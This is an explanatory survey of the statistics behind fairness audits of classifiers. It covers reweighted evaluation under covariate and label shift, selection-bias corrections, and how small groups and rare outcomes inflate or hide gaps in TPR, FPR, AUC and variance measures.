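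Pfohl and colleagues show that, of these cases, equal true and false positive rates can be expected only under label shift with a model that doesn't use group membership. Positives then have the same distribution of features in each group, and so the same distribution of scores, as do negatives. This holds however good or bad the model is. In every other case, even the best model will have equal error rates only by coincidence.

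Using group membership makes the error rates unequal, even when it makes the model more accurate. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that 50% of nursery staff and 10% of office workers have flu, and that labelling everyone with a fever positive gives a TPR of .80 and an FPR of .10 in both groups. An office worker with a fever then has only a 47% chance of having flu, so with a threshold of 50%, the best model that uses people's jobs would label no office workers positive. Its accuracy for them would rise from 89% to 90%, but its TPR would fall from .80 to zero. The AUC would still be .85 in both groups, because within each group the model would still rank people with a fever above people without one.

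### Weighted evaluation

To find out whether one of these differences explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose what to hold constant: the features, the true outcome or the model's score.
2. For each person in the test data, estimate the probability that someone with the same features (or outcome, or score) belongs to the group.
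3. Calculate the performance statistic for the whole test set, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract the result from the group's own unweighted statistic.
5. Resample the test data to get a confidence interval for the difference. If the difference is close to zero, the chosen variable can explain the gap.

For example, suppose the test data consist of groups A and C, and an auditor wants to know why C's TPR is low. Of the 700 high-risk people, 200 are in C, so each high-risk person gets a weight of 2/7. Of the 1,300 low-risk people, 800 are in C, so each low-risk person gets a weight of 8/13. The data contain 630 high-risk positives and 130 low-risk positives, which count as 180 and 80 after weighting. The weighted TPR is 180/260, or .69, the same as C's own, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap. If the auditor instead held the true outcome constant, every positive would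 get the same weight, and the weighted TPR would be 630/760, or .83. C's own TPR is .14 lower, so the outcome alone doesn't explain the gap.

The weights could instead be chosen to make the group resemble the population. But this requires dividing by the probability of belonging to the group, so the weights can be enormous when that probability is small. The weights in the main procedure can't exceed 1.

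The variable that explains a gap depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership:

| Difference between groups | Best model that ignores group membership | Best model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features or score | Features or score |
| Label shift | True outcome | Score |
| Outcome or presentation shift | None of the three | Score |

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions in seven simulated settings, each with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. The results generally matched the theory. Holding the true outcome constant removed the gaps only under label shift, and only when the model ignored group membership. For models that ignored group membership, holding features constant removed the gaps under covariate shift. It also removed them in a setting where the groups' features hardly overlapped, even though people with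 the same features had different risks in the two groups. When a person's group can almost be determined from their features, the reweighted population is practically the group itself, so the group is being compared with practically itself. An auditor who holds a long list of features constant could therefore make almost any gap seem explained.

They also tried the method on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, dividing people into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, as 20% of Hispanic workers and 50% of white workers did. Differences in features explained much of the performance gap, and adding group membership to the model improved its predictions only slightly. The other task was to predict whether a low-income person had public health insurance. Differences in features generally did not explain the gaps in this task,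 and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The income data look more like covariate shift than the insurance data do, although nobody knows the true causal structure of either.

The main weakness of weighted evaluation, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't distinguish gaps caused by a poorly fitted model from gaps caused by differences built into the data. Suppose a developer trains a model mostly on young people, so it predicts equally badly for old men and old women, and a larger share of the women than of the men in the test data are old. The model will do worse for women overall, but holding age constant will remove the gap. The auditor might then conclude that women are inherently harder to predict, when more training data from old people would have helped.

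In the income task, the model may have fit the smallest group poorly. Its scores were miscalibrated for this group, labelled "Other", which made up less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity to the model didn't solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have caused the miscalibration.

### Test samples with the wrong mix of cases

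So far the test data have had the same mix of cases as the population. If the mix differs, an auditor can measure the wrong gap even with unlimited data. Suppose that doctors diagnose a disease reliably in high-risk patients but record only half of the cases in low-risk patients, and the test set's positives come from these records. Group A's positives would then be 450 high-risk and 25 low-risk patients instead of 450 and 50, so its TPR would appear to be .95, and Group C's would appear to be .82. The measured gap would be .13 when the true gap is .21. Correcting the base rates wouldn't help, because the positives would still include too few low-risk patients.

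De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, propose a correction for this kind of selection bias. The correction requires a second dataset that represents the population but needn't include true outcomes. They assume that positives and negatives each consist of several overlapping subtypes. They also assume that the subtypes are the same everywhere, but that their shares can differ between groups and between the test sample and the population. An algorithm estimates these shares from both datasets. The auditor then gives more weight to people whose subtype is underrepresented in the test sample.

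The researchers tested the method on simulated data with two groups. Without correction, the average error in the fairness gaps grew with the selection bias, reaching .25 to .4 in the most biased samples. With correction, it grew only slightly. One version of the method estimates each group's error rates from its own labelled cases. Another uses labelled cases from everyone, reweighted to resemble the group, which worked better when one group was very small. The tests favoured the method, since the simulated data followed its assumptions and the researchers gave it the correct number of subtypes.

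De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also applied the second version to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from a patient database that often omits ancestry, so an ordinary audit was impossible. The method estimated TPRs, FPRs and positive predictive values for people of European (non-Finnish) ancestry and four other groups. The largest gaps were about .01, .005 and .02, respectively. Fifteen of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, but the researchers concluded there was minimal evidence of unfairness because the gaps were so small. There is no way to check the corrected figures against true values here.

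Pfohl and colleagues warn that selection bias can also invalidate their weighted evaluation unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

### Is a gap unfair if case mix explains it?

The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and co-authors, argues that error rates can differ between groups even when each person gets the best decision. Its example is screening for diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2%. Using this threshold for everyone gives each patient the decision with the best expected result, even if error rates then differ between groups.

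Equalising the rates would mean making worse decisions about some people. To raise C's TPR to .90, for example, the model would have to label 540 of C's 800 low-risk people positive, which would find 54 more true cases but raise C's FPR from .03 to .68. In Broward County, equalising FPRs would mean detaining white defendants above a risk of 17% but black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reverses these thresholds, but the reversed thresholds would widen the gap in FPRs.) The same version acknowledges that past discrimination contributed to differences in reoffending, but argues that it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying those differences.

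The opposite argument is that the model's errors harm people even when its scores are correct. If a positive label leads to treatment, 31% of the sick people in group C will go untreated, compared with 10% in group A.

A model is also the best possible only for the features that someone chose to give it. The 2018 version describes a hypothetical bank that predicts defaults from zip codes alone. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, but more of the black applicants live in areas with high default rates. The bank's scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank can use them to reject nearly all black applicants, including those it would have found creditworthy if it had looked at their finances. A weighted evaluation that held the score constant would not detect this problem.

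This second objection is stronger for group B than for group C. The scores separate high-risk people from low-risk people as clearly in C as in A, but they hardly distinguish between people in B. If an organisation could collect more informative features for B, it shouldn't treat the current mix of scores as a fact about the group.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgements also depend on the cause of a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people about a hypothetical cancer predictor for two races. Participants saw how accurate a model trained on each race alone would be, then rated the fairness of three joint models. One gave both races the higher accuracy, one gave both the average, and one kept the original gap. When the original accuracies were equal, participants preferred equal treatment. When they differed by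 ten percentage points, the model that kept the gap got the highest average rating, even though giving both races the higher accuracy would have helped one without hurting the other.

The preference was weaker when a shortage of data could explain the gap. Participants usually rated keeping the gap as significantly fairer when the race with lower accuracy had more training data, but their ratings of the three models didn't differ significantly when that race had less. Most participants were young and well educated and had some knowledge of machine learning, so the results may not apply to the public or to the patients whose cancers the model would miss.

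## How large a gap does chance produce when a group or an outcome is rare?

Chance alone can easily produce a gap of ten percentage points. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, a tenth of them women, and a tenth of each group are positive. If the model's underlying true positive rate (TPR) is .80 for both women and men, the observed rates will differ by about 11 points on average. If half of the people were women and half of each group were positive, the average difference would be about 3 points.

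### Counting positives

A group's TPR depends only on its positives, so what matters is how many of them the test set contains:

positives in the group = test-set size × group share × base rate

For the women in the first test set, this is 1,000 × .10 × .10 = 10, and for the men it is 90. A random sample won't contain exactly these numbers, but they are close enough for working out the likely error.

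The model finds each positive with a probability equal to its true TPR. If a group has *m* positives, the standard error of its observed TPR (roughly, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one) is √(TPR × (1 − TPR)/*m*). The errors in the two groups are independent, so their squared standard errors add:

standard error of the gap = √(.80 × .20/10 + .80 × .20/90) = .133

In large samples, the error in the gap follows a normal curve. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proved this for gaps in selection rates and then extended it to other statistics, including the TPR. The average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about .80, times the standard error, which gives the 11 points. With ten positives, the normal curve is only an approximation, but a usable one.

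| Women's share | Base rate | Positive women | Positive men | Standard error of the TPR gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 250 | .036 | .029 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 450 | .060 | .048 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 50 | .080 | .064 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 90 | .133 | .106 |

Chance produces a larger gap here when the outcome is rare than when the group is equally rare. Both middle rows have 50 positive women, but the row with the rare outcome also has only 50 positive men, compared with 450 in the row with the rare group.

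Researchers often treat a gap below .10 as acceptable, a convention that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* follows for selection rates. If an auditor applied the same threshold to TPRs, a model that is equally accurate for both groups would fail by chance nearly half the time in the last row of the table and about one time in 200 in the first.

When positives are rare, estimates of the false positive rate are much more precise than estimates of the true positive rate (TPR). The last test set has 90 negative women and 810 negative men. If the false positive rate is .10 in both groups, the standard error of the gap between them is .033, a quarter of the standard error of the TPR gap. Some equalized-odds measures are defined as the larger of the two gaps, so an auditor who uses one here will mostly be reporting noise in the TPR.

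Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan studies of diagnostic tests, where the TPR is called sensitivity. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use Buderer's formula, which divides the required number of positives by the prevalence of the disease. To estimate a sensitivity of .80 to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a prevalence of 20%, a researcher needs 3,415 patients. A fairness auditor also has to divide by the group's share of the test set, so the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of it would take about 34,000 people.

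It's easy to forget to divide the required number of cases by their prevalence to get the total sample size. Topcu, Subaşı and Saydın (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions*, planned for at least 278 patients to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points. While revising the paper, they noticed that they had applied the formula to all patients instead of only to those with lesions. They had needed 196 patients with lesions, or about 784 in total. They had enrolled 300, of whom 74 had lesions, so their margin of error was about 8 points.

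Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, suggest using the number of positives in a subgroup to judge whether there is enough data to act on a gap. They would consider this number alongside the size of the gap and the uncertainty around it when deciding what to do after an audit.

### Groups too small to show a difference

If a group is too small, no result from it can be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated these "resolution limits" for selection rates. If a model labels 90% of the population negative, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can show that the model disadvantages it, even if the model labels every one of them negative. This is because 35 people drawn at random would all be labeled negative about 2.5% of the time (.90 to the power of 35), which is the usual cutoff for one tail of a two-sided test. If the model labels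 half of the population negative, a group of ten is large enough, but only if at least nine of its members are labeled negative.

The same reasoning applies to the ten positive women. Suppose the men's TPR is exactly .80. Even if the model found all ten women, we couldn't conclude that it worked better for them, because a model with a TPR of .80 finds ten out of ten about 11% of the time. We could conclude that it worked worse only if it found four or fewer. A non-significant gap in a group this small therefore provides very little evidence about whether the model is fair.

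### Why unsigned gaps are too large on average

Over many audits, sampling error averages out of a signed gap but inflates an absolute gap. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. The upward bias is greatest when there is no true gap. With a standard error of .133, the average absolute gap is .11 when the true gap is zero, .135 when it is .10, and .21 when it is .20. So a model with a true gap of 10 points looks, on average, only 3 points worse than a model with none. ABROCA has the same bias because it is an area and can't be negative.

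With more than two groups, auditors often report the highest rate minus the lowest. Because this compares the two extremes, chance inflates it, and more so when there are more groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies text, audited by the author's age (15 groups) and by language (40 groups). Suppose the model is right 90% of the time for every group and the auditor divides 5,000 people evenly among the groups. The expected difference between the best and worst groups is then about 6 percentage points for age and 12 for language, so an auditor would probably conclude that language was the bigger problem.

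Kristian Lum and her co-authors examined six summary measures, most of them from fairness papers or open-source toolkits. These included the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, the average distance from the mean, and the variance across groups. They used Jensen's inequality on each group's distance from the mean to prove that some of these measures are too high on average. They then simulated all six, dividing about 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, with true performance spread evenly between a lower bound and .90. Over 1,000 simulations per setting, every measure overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. Lum told a 2022 workshop that this growth "is just statistical noise", according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). The error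 doesn't necessarily grow with the number of groups when group sizes are unequal, because a few very small groups can cause more bias than many medium-sized ones.

The COMPAS test set in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A rate calculated from one person can only be 0 or 1. One model's equalized-odds gap was 1.000, the largest possible value, with those eight people included and .296 without them.

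Including the tiny groups also reversed the conclusion about whether an intervention worked. After a logistic regression model's decision thresholds were adjusted to equalise selection rates, the gap between the highest and lowest rates appeared to grow from .545 to .714 with all groups included. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test set, it shrank from .385 to .187.

Leaving out small groups removes this noise, but then nobody checks how the model treats them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) warns that auditors who exclude such groups, or merge them into an "other" category, may miss harms to their members. The paper instead proposes a regression method that it reports can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

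### Correcting the variance across groups

The variance is the easiest of the six measures to correct because its bias has an exact formula. Each group's observed rate is its true rate plus an independent error, and the spread of the errors adds to the spread of the true rates:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of .80 in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the expected variance in observed accuracy is .80 × .20/50 = .0032, or a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. If the group sizes instead range evenly from 10 to 90, the total number of people is the same, but the expected variance rises to about .0044 because the small groups add more sampling variance than the large ones remove.

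The obvious correction is to subtract an estimate of the average squared standard error. Lum and colleagues trace this method to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. For two groups, it amounts to squaring the gap and subtracting its squared standard error. An observed gap of .20 with a standard error of .133 becomes √(.040 − .018), or about .15. An observed gap of .11 gives a negative number, which they would replace with zero. (Replacing negative estimates with zero brings back a little of the upward bias.)

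A complication arises when an auditor wants an interval around the corrected variance. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws people from the test data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. The original test data already contain sampling error, and every redraw adds about the same amount again. Subtracting the error once therefore leaves the bootstrap values too high. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both parts. For a group of *n* people with a rate of *Y* in the redrawn data, the amount to average across groups and subtract is:

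*Y*(1 − *Y*) × (2/*n* − 1/*n*²)

They tested the estimator on 100 groups with about 5,000 people in total. In half of the scenarios every group had a true performance of .80, and in the other half performance ranged from .10 to .90. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated datasets in which a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
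|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal group sizes | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |
| Equal performance, unequal group sizes | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Unequal performance, equal group sizes | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal performance, unequal group sizes | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals were wrong every time.

Lum and colleagues then trained a model to identify high earners in the Adult census data. It was 87.3% accurate on a test set of about 14,700 people, with about 130 in the smallest of five racial groups and about 15 in the smallest of eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in TPRs excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would normally read as a statistically significant disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The correction made a particularly large difference for the TPR, which is calculated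 only from high earners, a minority in this dataset.

The original significant result was not good evidence of a disparity. An observed variance is zero only when every group has exactly the same observed rate, so an uncorrected interval will almost always exclude zero, however fair the model is. The corrected intervals show only that these data are compatible with equal TPRs, not that the TPRs are equal.

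The correction is also weakest for the smallest groups. If the model finds all of a group's positives or none of them, *Y*(1 − *Y*) is zero, so the formula gives that group's rate no sampling error. This always happens when a group has only one positive. Many of the groups that Lum and colleagues formed by combining race with age contained only one person.

### Too few possible values

Rates from small groups are imprecise, and because only a few values are possible, their accuracy doesn't improve steadily as the group grows. If the true TPR is .80 and a group has six positives, the observed rate has a 39% chance of being within 10 points of it, because .83 is the only possible value that close. With seven positives, both .71 and .86 are close enough, and the chance rises to 64%. With nine, it drops to 60%.

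Briscoe and colleagues call this "jaggedness" and show that it comes from the limited number of confusion matrices a small group can have. A group of *n* people has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6 possible matrices, which is 56 for five people, 286 for ten and 176,851 for a hundred. In a small group, each matrix is a large share of the total, so adding one person can noticeably change the distribution of possible scores.

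They call the result a sample-size-induced bias and study it in fifteen metrics, including the TPR, false positive rate, precision, accuracy and selection rate. They acknowledge that this is not bias in the usual statistical sense. In the example above, the observed TPR averages .80 whether the group has six positives or nine. The number of positives affects how often the observed TPR lands close to .80, and therefore how often the group will cross a fixed cutoff such as a gap of .10.

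In their experiments, the effect was significant for groups of fewer than 50 people and negligible at about 100. But these are total group sizes, and a group of 100 people with a base rate of 10% has only ten positives.

Some metrics are undefined for some of the possible matrices. The TPR, for example, can't be calculated for a group with no positives. Briscoe and colleagues counted such cases for 21 metrics. For a group of ten people, the TPR is undefined for 11 of the 286 matrices, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four cells in one number, is undefined for 40. The F1 score, an average of precision and the TPR, is undefined for 66 if an auditor computes it from those two rates, but for only one if they use the simplified formula.

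These counts can understate the problem because the matrices are not equally likely. Only 11 of the 286 matrices, about 4%, have no positives, but with a base rate of 10%, a group of ten people has a 35% chance of containing no positives.

Filling in the missing values can also be misleading. To avoid undefined results, Briscoe and colleagues added a tiny number to every cell, which gives a group with no positives a TPR of exactly .50. With this substitution, the average error in the TPR rose as samples grew from one person to about eight, so the smallest samples appeared the most accurate.

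### Borrowing information from a larger group

Briscoe and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which compare the small group with a larger reference group, such as everyone else in the dataset.

Briscoe and colleagues' MATCH test measures how unusual the small group's score would be if the group had the same underlying rates as the reference group. If the reference group's accuracy is .75, a model with the same true accuracy on a group of 100 people would classify 75 of them correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 4.33. An observed accuracy of .80 is higher than about 90% of the results that chance would produce, so it is not especially surprising. For the TPR, the test must also account for the number of positives, which varies from sample to sample. The test treats the reference group's rates as exact, so it will overstate how unusual a gap is when that group is small too.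 Briscoe and colleagues suggest adding this uncertainty in future work.

Cross-prior smoothing, the other remedy, changes the estimate itself. The auditor converts the reference group's confusion matrix into proportions, multiplies them by a constant λ, and adds the results to the small group's counts. This is like adding λ imaginary people who resemble the reference group.

For example, suppose the model finds five of the ten positive women, for a TPR of .50, while 8% of the men are true positives and 2% are false negatives. With λ = 20, the auditor adds twenty imaginary people to the women's data in the men's proportions, including 1.6 true positives and 0.4 false negatives. The smoothed TPR is 6.6/12, or .55. The change is small because the outcome is rare, so only two of the twenty imaginary people are positive.

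Briscoe and colleagues tested smoothing on COMPAS and on a newer census dataset. For each of ten groups, they drew a million samples at each size from 5 to 150 people and compared each sample's score with the score for the whole group. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all fifteen metrics. Values of the smoothing parameter λ between 5 and 20 worked well, while values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. Briscoe and colleagues recommend a reference group of at least 100 people.

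Smoothing also shrinks real differences between groups, so a lower average error may not be what an auditor needs. On average, smoothing removes a share λ/(*n* + λ) of the true difference in each cell's proportion, which is half when there are 20 people and λ = 20. In the COMPAS data that Briscoe and colleagues used, the base rate was 42% for black defendants and 31% for everyone else. With the same λ, smoothed estimates from samples of 20 black defendants would average 36.5%.

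If a group has no positives, smoothing gives it the reference group's TPR. The gap, which is undefined without smoothing, becomes zero, and an auditor who saw only the smoothed figures could conclude that the groups are treated equally when there is no evidence either way.

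## What have simulations found for threshold-based statistics?

Simulations have found that when one group has only ten people, a model with identical error rates in two groups can easily show a measured gap of 10 percentage points or more in either direction. Another study, which listed every possible result of a small audit, concluded that gaps in accuracy and selection rate are the most reliable for imbalanced data. That conclusion is easy to misread because selection rates depend directly on base rates.

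### What a simulation can separate

In real data, nobody knows a model's true error rates, so nobody can say how much of a measured gap comes from imbalance. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true error rates and can change one thing at a time:

1. Give the model the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups.
2. Generate many test sets for each mix of group sizes and outcomes.
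3. Record the average gap and its spread. An average other than zero means that the mix has shifted the statistic's true value, while a wide spread means a lot of sampling error.
4. Repeat with a planted difference in accuracy, to check that the statistic responds to it.

The table shows the results this procedure would give in the long run on test sets of 1,000 people. The model has a TPR of .80 and an FPR of .10, except that the women's TPR is .65 in the rows with a planted difference. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, with its standard error in parentheses.

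| | Women | Positive (women, men) | TPR gap | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imbalance | 500 | 50%, 50% | 0 (.036) | 0 (.022) |
| Group imbalance | 100 | 50%, 50% | 0 (.060) | 0 (.037) |
| Outcome imbalance | 500 | 10%, 10% | 0 (.080) | 0 (.020) |
| Base-rate difference | 500 | 10%, 50% | 0 (.062) | .28 (.021) |
| Planted difference | 500 | 50%, 50% | .15 (.039) | .075 (.024) |
| Planted difference, outcome imbalance | 500 | 10%, 10% | .15 (.088) | .015 (.020) |
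| Planted difference, group and outcome imbalance | 100 | 10%, 10% | .15 (.157) | .015 (.034) |

The selection-rate gap has the smaller standard error in every row, but a base-rate difference moves it much further than the planted difference does. When the outcome is rare, the planted difference moves the selection-rate gap by less than one standard error, compared with 1.7 standard errors for the TPR gap. Even the TPR gap is unreliable in the last row, because in about one test set in six the model would seem to find a larger share of the positive women than of the positive men.

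Holding error rates fixed while base rates change means assuming what Pfohl and colleagues call label shift. If the groups differed in other ways, the gap in true positive rates would usually change too.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues, 2018), from the company Civis Analytics, was an early study that deliberately added bias to data. The researchers used records of about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated the true outcome as positive if the score was .5 or more. To create sampling bias, they kept every black person, 80% of high-scoring white people and 20% of low-scoring white people. To create label bias, they moved the cutoff for a positive label to .3 for white people and .7 for black people. They trained a model on data with neither bias,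 each bias alone, and both, and calculated six fairness measures each time.

The researchers ran the simulation twice. The first time, they used only data from white people and assigned race labels at random, so the true base rates were equal. All six measures correctly rated the data without planted bias as the least biased. The second time, they kept the real race labels, and the base rates were 54% for white people and 12% for black people. All six measures then showed substantial bias even when the researchers had planted none, and most barely responded to planted label bias.

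This study doesn't fully separate imbalance from inaccuracy, because Hinnefeld and colleagues retrained the model on each version of the data, so its errors could also change. The sampling bias they introduced was also largely a change in base rates. In the second experiment, it raised the white base rate from 54% to about 82% and left the black base rate at 12%.

### Equal errors in unequal groups

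Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, ran a simulation that closely follows the first three steps. They generated true outcomes for a small group and a large one, then created predictions by flipping each outcome with the same fixed probability for everyone. At an error rate of 10%, the predictions wrongly flag 10% of negatives and miss 10% of positives in both groups, on average. They trained no model, so training could not cause a gap between the groups.

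In 2026, Choi and colleagues published an expanded journal version that also covers the AUC. For the AUC, they drew the scores of positives and negatives from two overlapping normal distributions, the same distance apart in both groups.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| People in total | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| People in the small group | 10 to 400, or 10 to 4,000 |
| Share of positives, set separately for each group | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% |
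| Error rate, the same in both groups | 10% to 90% in steps of 10 |
| AUC, the same in both groups | .6, .7, .8 or .9 |

This gives 3,600 combinations for the error rates and 1,600 for the AUC. Choi and colleagues ran each combination 100 times and reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap, which they defined as the small group's value minus the large group's. The conference paper gives these ranges for the FPR gap, with 10,000 people in total:

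| Positives | Error rate | Small group of 10 | Small group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −.105 to .187 | −.019 to .028 |
| 30% | 90% | −.191 to .104 | −.031 to .024 |
| 5% | 10% | −.103 to .126 | −.023 to .028 |
| 40% | 10% | −.105 to .234 | −.024 to .037 |

The number of people in the small group, rather than their share of the dataset, had by far the largest effect. When the dataset had 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the first range for a group of ten was −.115 to .188, almost the same as before, although the group's share was ten times as large.

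The ranges for groups of ten are easy to reproduce by hand. A group of ten with 30% positives has seven negatives. If the model wrongly flags none of them, the group's FPR is zero and the gap is about −.10. If it flags two, the gap is 2/7 − .10, or about .19. Two false positives give a gap of .23 when there are six negatives and .12 when there are nine.

The conference paper concluded that the error rate and the share of positives did not significantly affect the spread, but the journal version concluded that both do. The conference paper's comparisons could hardly have shown an effect. An error rate has the same standard error at 10% as at 90%, so the first two rows of the table are close to mirror images. At an error rate of 50%, the standard error would have been about 1.7 times as large.

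The share of positives had little effect because the FPR depends only on negatives. Raising the share of positives from 5% to 40% reduces the share of negatives from 95% to 60%, which increases the standard error of the FPR by only about a quarter. But it multiplies the number of positives by eight, which cuts the standard error of the TPR by almost two thirds. The share of positives therefore most affects statistics calculated from positives, at least when positives are the rarer outcome.

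The gap in false negative rate (1 − TPR), for example, ranged from −.12 to .902 for a group of ten people with 5% positives. These figures fit a group with exactly one positive person. If the model finds that person, the gap is about −.10, and if it misses them, the gap is about .90. Choi and colleagues say that the gap can be "substantially inflated" in such cases. But the model misses this person only 10% of the time, so the average gap is zero. Most audits of such a group would therefore show the model doing slightly better for it, while a few would show it doing far worse.

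The AUC also depends heavily on the number of positives. These are the journal version's ranges for a small group of ten in a dataset of 1,000:

| True AUC | Positives in the small group | Positives in the large group | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | 10% | 10% | −.561 to .404 |
| .6 | 10% | 40% | −.601 to .416 |
| .6 | 40% | 10% | −.388 to .275 |
| .6 | 40% | 40% | −.232 to .286 |
| .9 | 10% | 10% | −.339 to .121 |
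| .9 | 10% | 40% | −.554 to .111 |

When 10% of the small group is positive, its AUC depends on how one positive person ranks against nine negatives. At 40%, the AUC averages over four positives, so the range of observed values is narrower. A higher true AUC also narrows the range and makes it lopsided, because the observed AUC can't exceed 1.

The ends of these ranges are approximate. The last two rows differ only in the outcomes of the 990 people in the large group, whose AUC is measured precisely in both cases, so the two ranges should be nearly identical. Yet one starts at −.339 and the other at −.554. Most of this difference probably comes from running each combination only 100 times, since the 5th percentile then depends on a handful of extreme results.

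Choi and colleagues also found wider ranges for precision in small groups. But precision depends on base rates, so when these differ between groups, the simulated gaps reflect both sampling error and a difference in true precision.

### Can an audit detect a planted difference?

None of the simulations by Choi and colleagues included a real difference in accuracy between groups, so they show how easily imbalance creates a false gap but not how often it hides a real one.

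*FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for finding subgroups for which a model performs poorly, covers both questions. Its simulations used prediction losses, which measure how wrong each prediction is, for two groups of equal size. The loss had a standard deviation of .5 in each group, and the planted difference in average loss ranged from 0 to .4. When the planted difference was zero, any detection was a false alarm. The test sets had between 100 and 1,000 people.

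The method's fluctuation test detected moderate differences of .15 to .20 reasonably often, but its permutation test almost never did. In a second simulation with 500 people and unequal groups, the fluctuation test still worked well when the smaller group made up 20% of the sample. This is consistent with the small change in standard error, which rises only from .045 with equal groups to .056 with an 80/20 split. The smaller group still has 100 people, and the average loss uses all of them, whereas a TPR would use only the positives.

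Simulating a known difference between groups can also show that a statistic moves in the wrong direction. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* created an unfair scenario by adding random noise to the minority's predictions only. For logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from about .05 to .11, but the paper's fairness index also rose, from .59 to .72, where 1 means perfectly fair.

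The paper also proposes a test that corrects for group sizes. The index compares curves showing how errors accumulate in each group, and when the groups differ in size, the curves are expected to differ even if the model treats everyone alike. The test subtracts this expected difference, then compares what remains with the results of randomly shuffling people's group labels. For logistic regression, the *p*-value was .70 before the noise and .0009 after it, and the test gave the right answer for all four classifiers. But these results come from a single simulated dataset, so they don't show how often the test would be wrong.

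### Listing every possible confusion matrix

Brzezinski and colleagues listed all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 people among the eight cells of two groups' confusion matrices, rather than simulating a particular model. For each one, they calculated the gaps between the groups in accuracy, selection rate, TPR, FPR, positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). They weighted every possibility equally and compared the distributions of these gaps at different shares of positives and different group sizes.

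They then checked each gap for eight properties:

| Property | Gaps that have it |
|---|---|
| Same distribution at any share of positives | None |
| Same distribution at any group sizes | TPR and FPR, apart from undefined values |
| Many possible values at any mix | Accuracy and selection rate |
| Distribution always symmetrical around zero | All except PPV and NPV |
| Same behaviour with rare positives as with rare negatives | Accuracy and selection rate |
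| Same behaviour whichever group is small | All except PPV and NPV |
| Nearly constant chance of a gap of exactly zero | Accuracy and selection rate |
| Defined whenever both groups contain someone | Accuracy and selection rate |

Brzezinski and colleagues concluded that accuracy and selection-rate gaps "can be considered the most reliable for imbalanced datasets". They warned against relying on the TPR gap when positives are rare or on the FPR gap when negatives are rare. They recommended gaps in predictive values mainly for data with fairly balanced outcomes and groups.

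They also found, more surprisingly, that a perfect equal-opportunity score, meaning a TPR gap of exactly zero, is more likely when positives are rare, because the gap can then take few other values. Suppose that only two of the 56 people are positive. There are ten ways to place them among the four cells for positives (found or missed, in either group). In six of these, both positives belong to the same group, so the gap is undefined. In the other four, each group has one positive. The gap is zero if the model finds both or misses both, and +1 or −1 if it finds only one, depending on which group that person belongs to.

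The gap is therefore exactly zero in 20% of all possibilities and in half of those where it is defined. With 28 positives, the gap is zero in only 103 of the 4,495 ways to place them, or about 2%.

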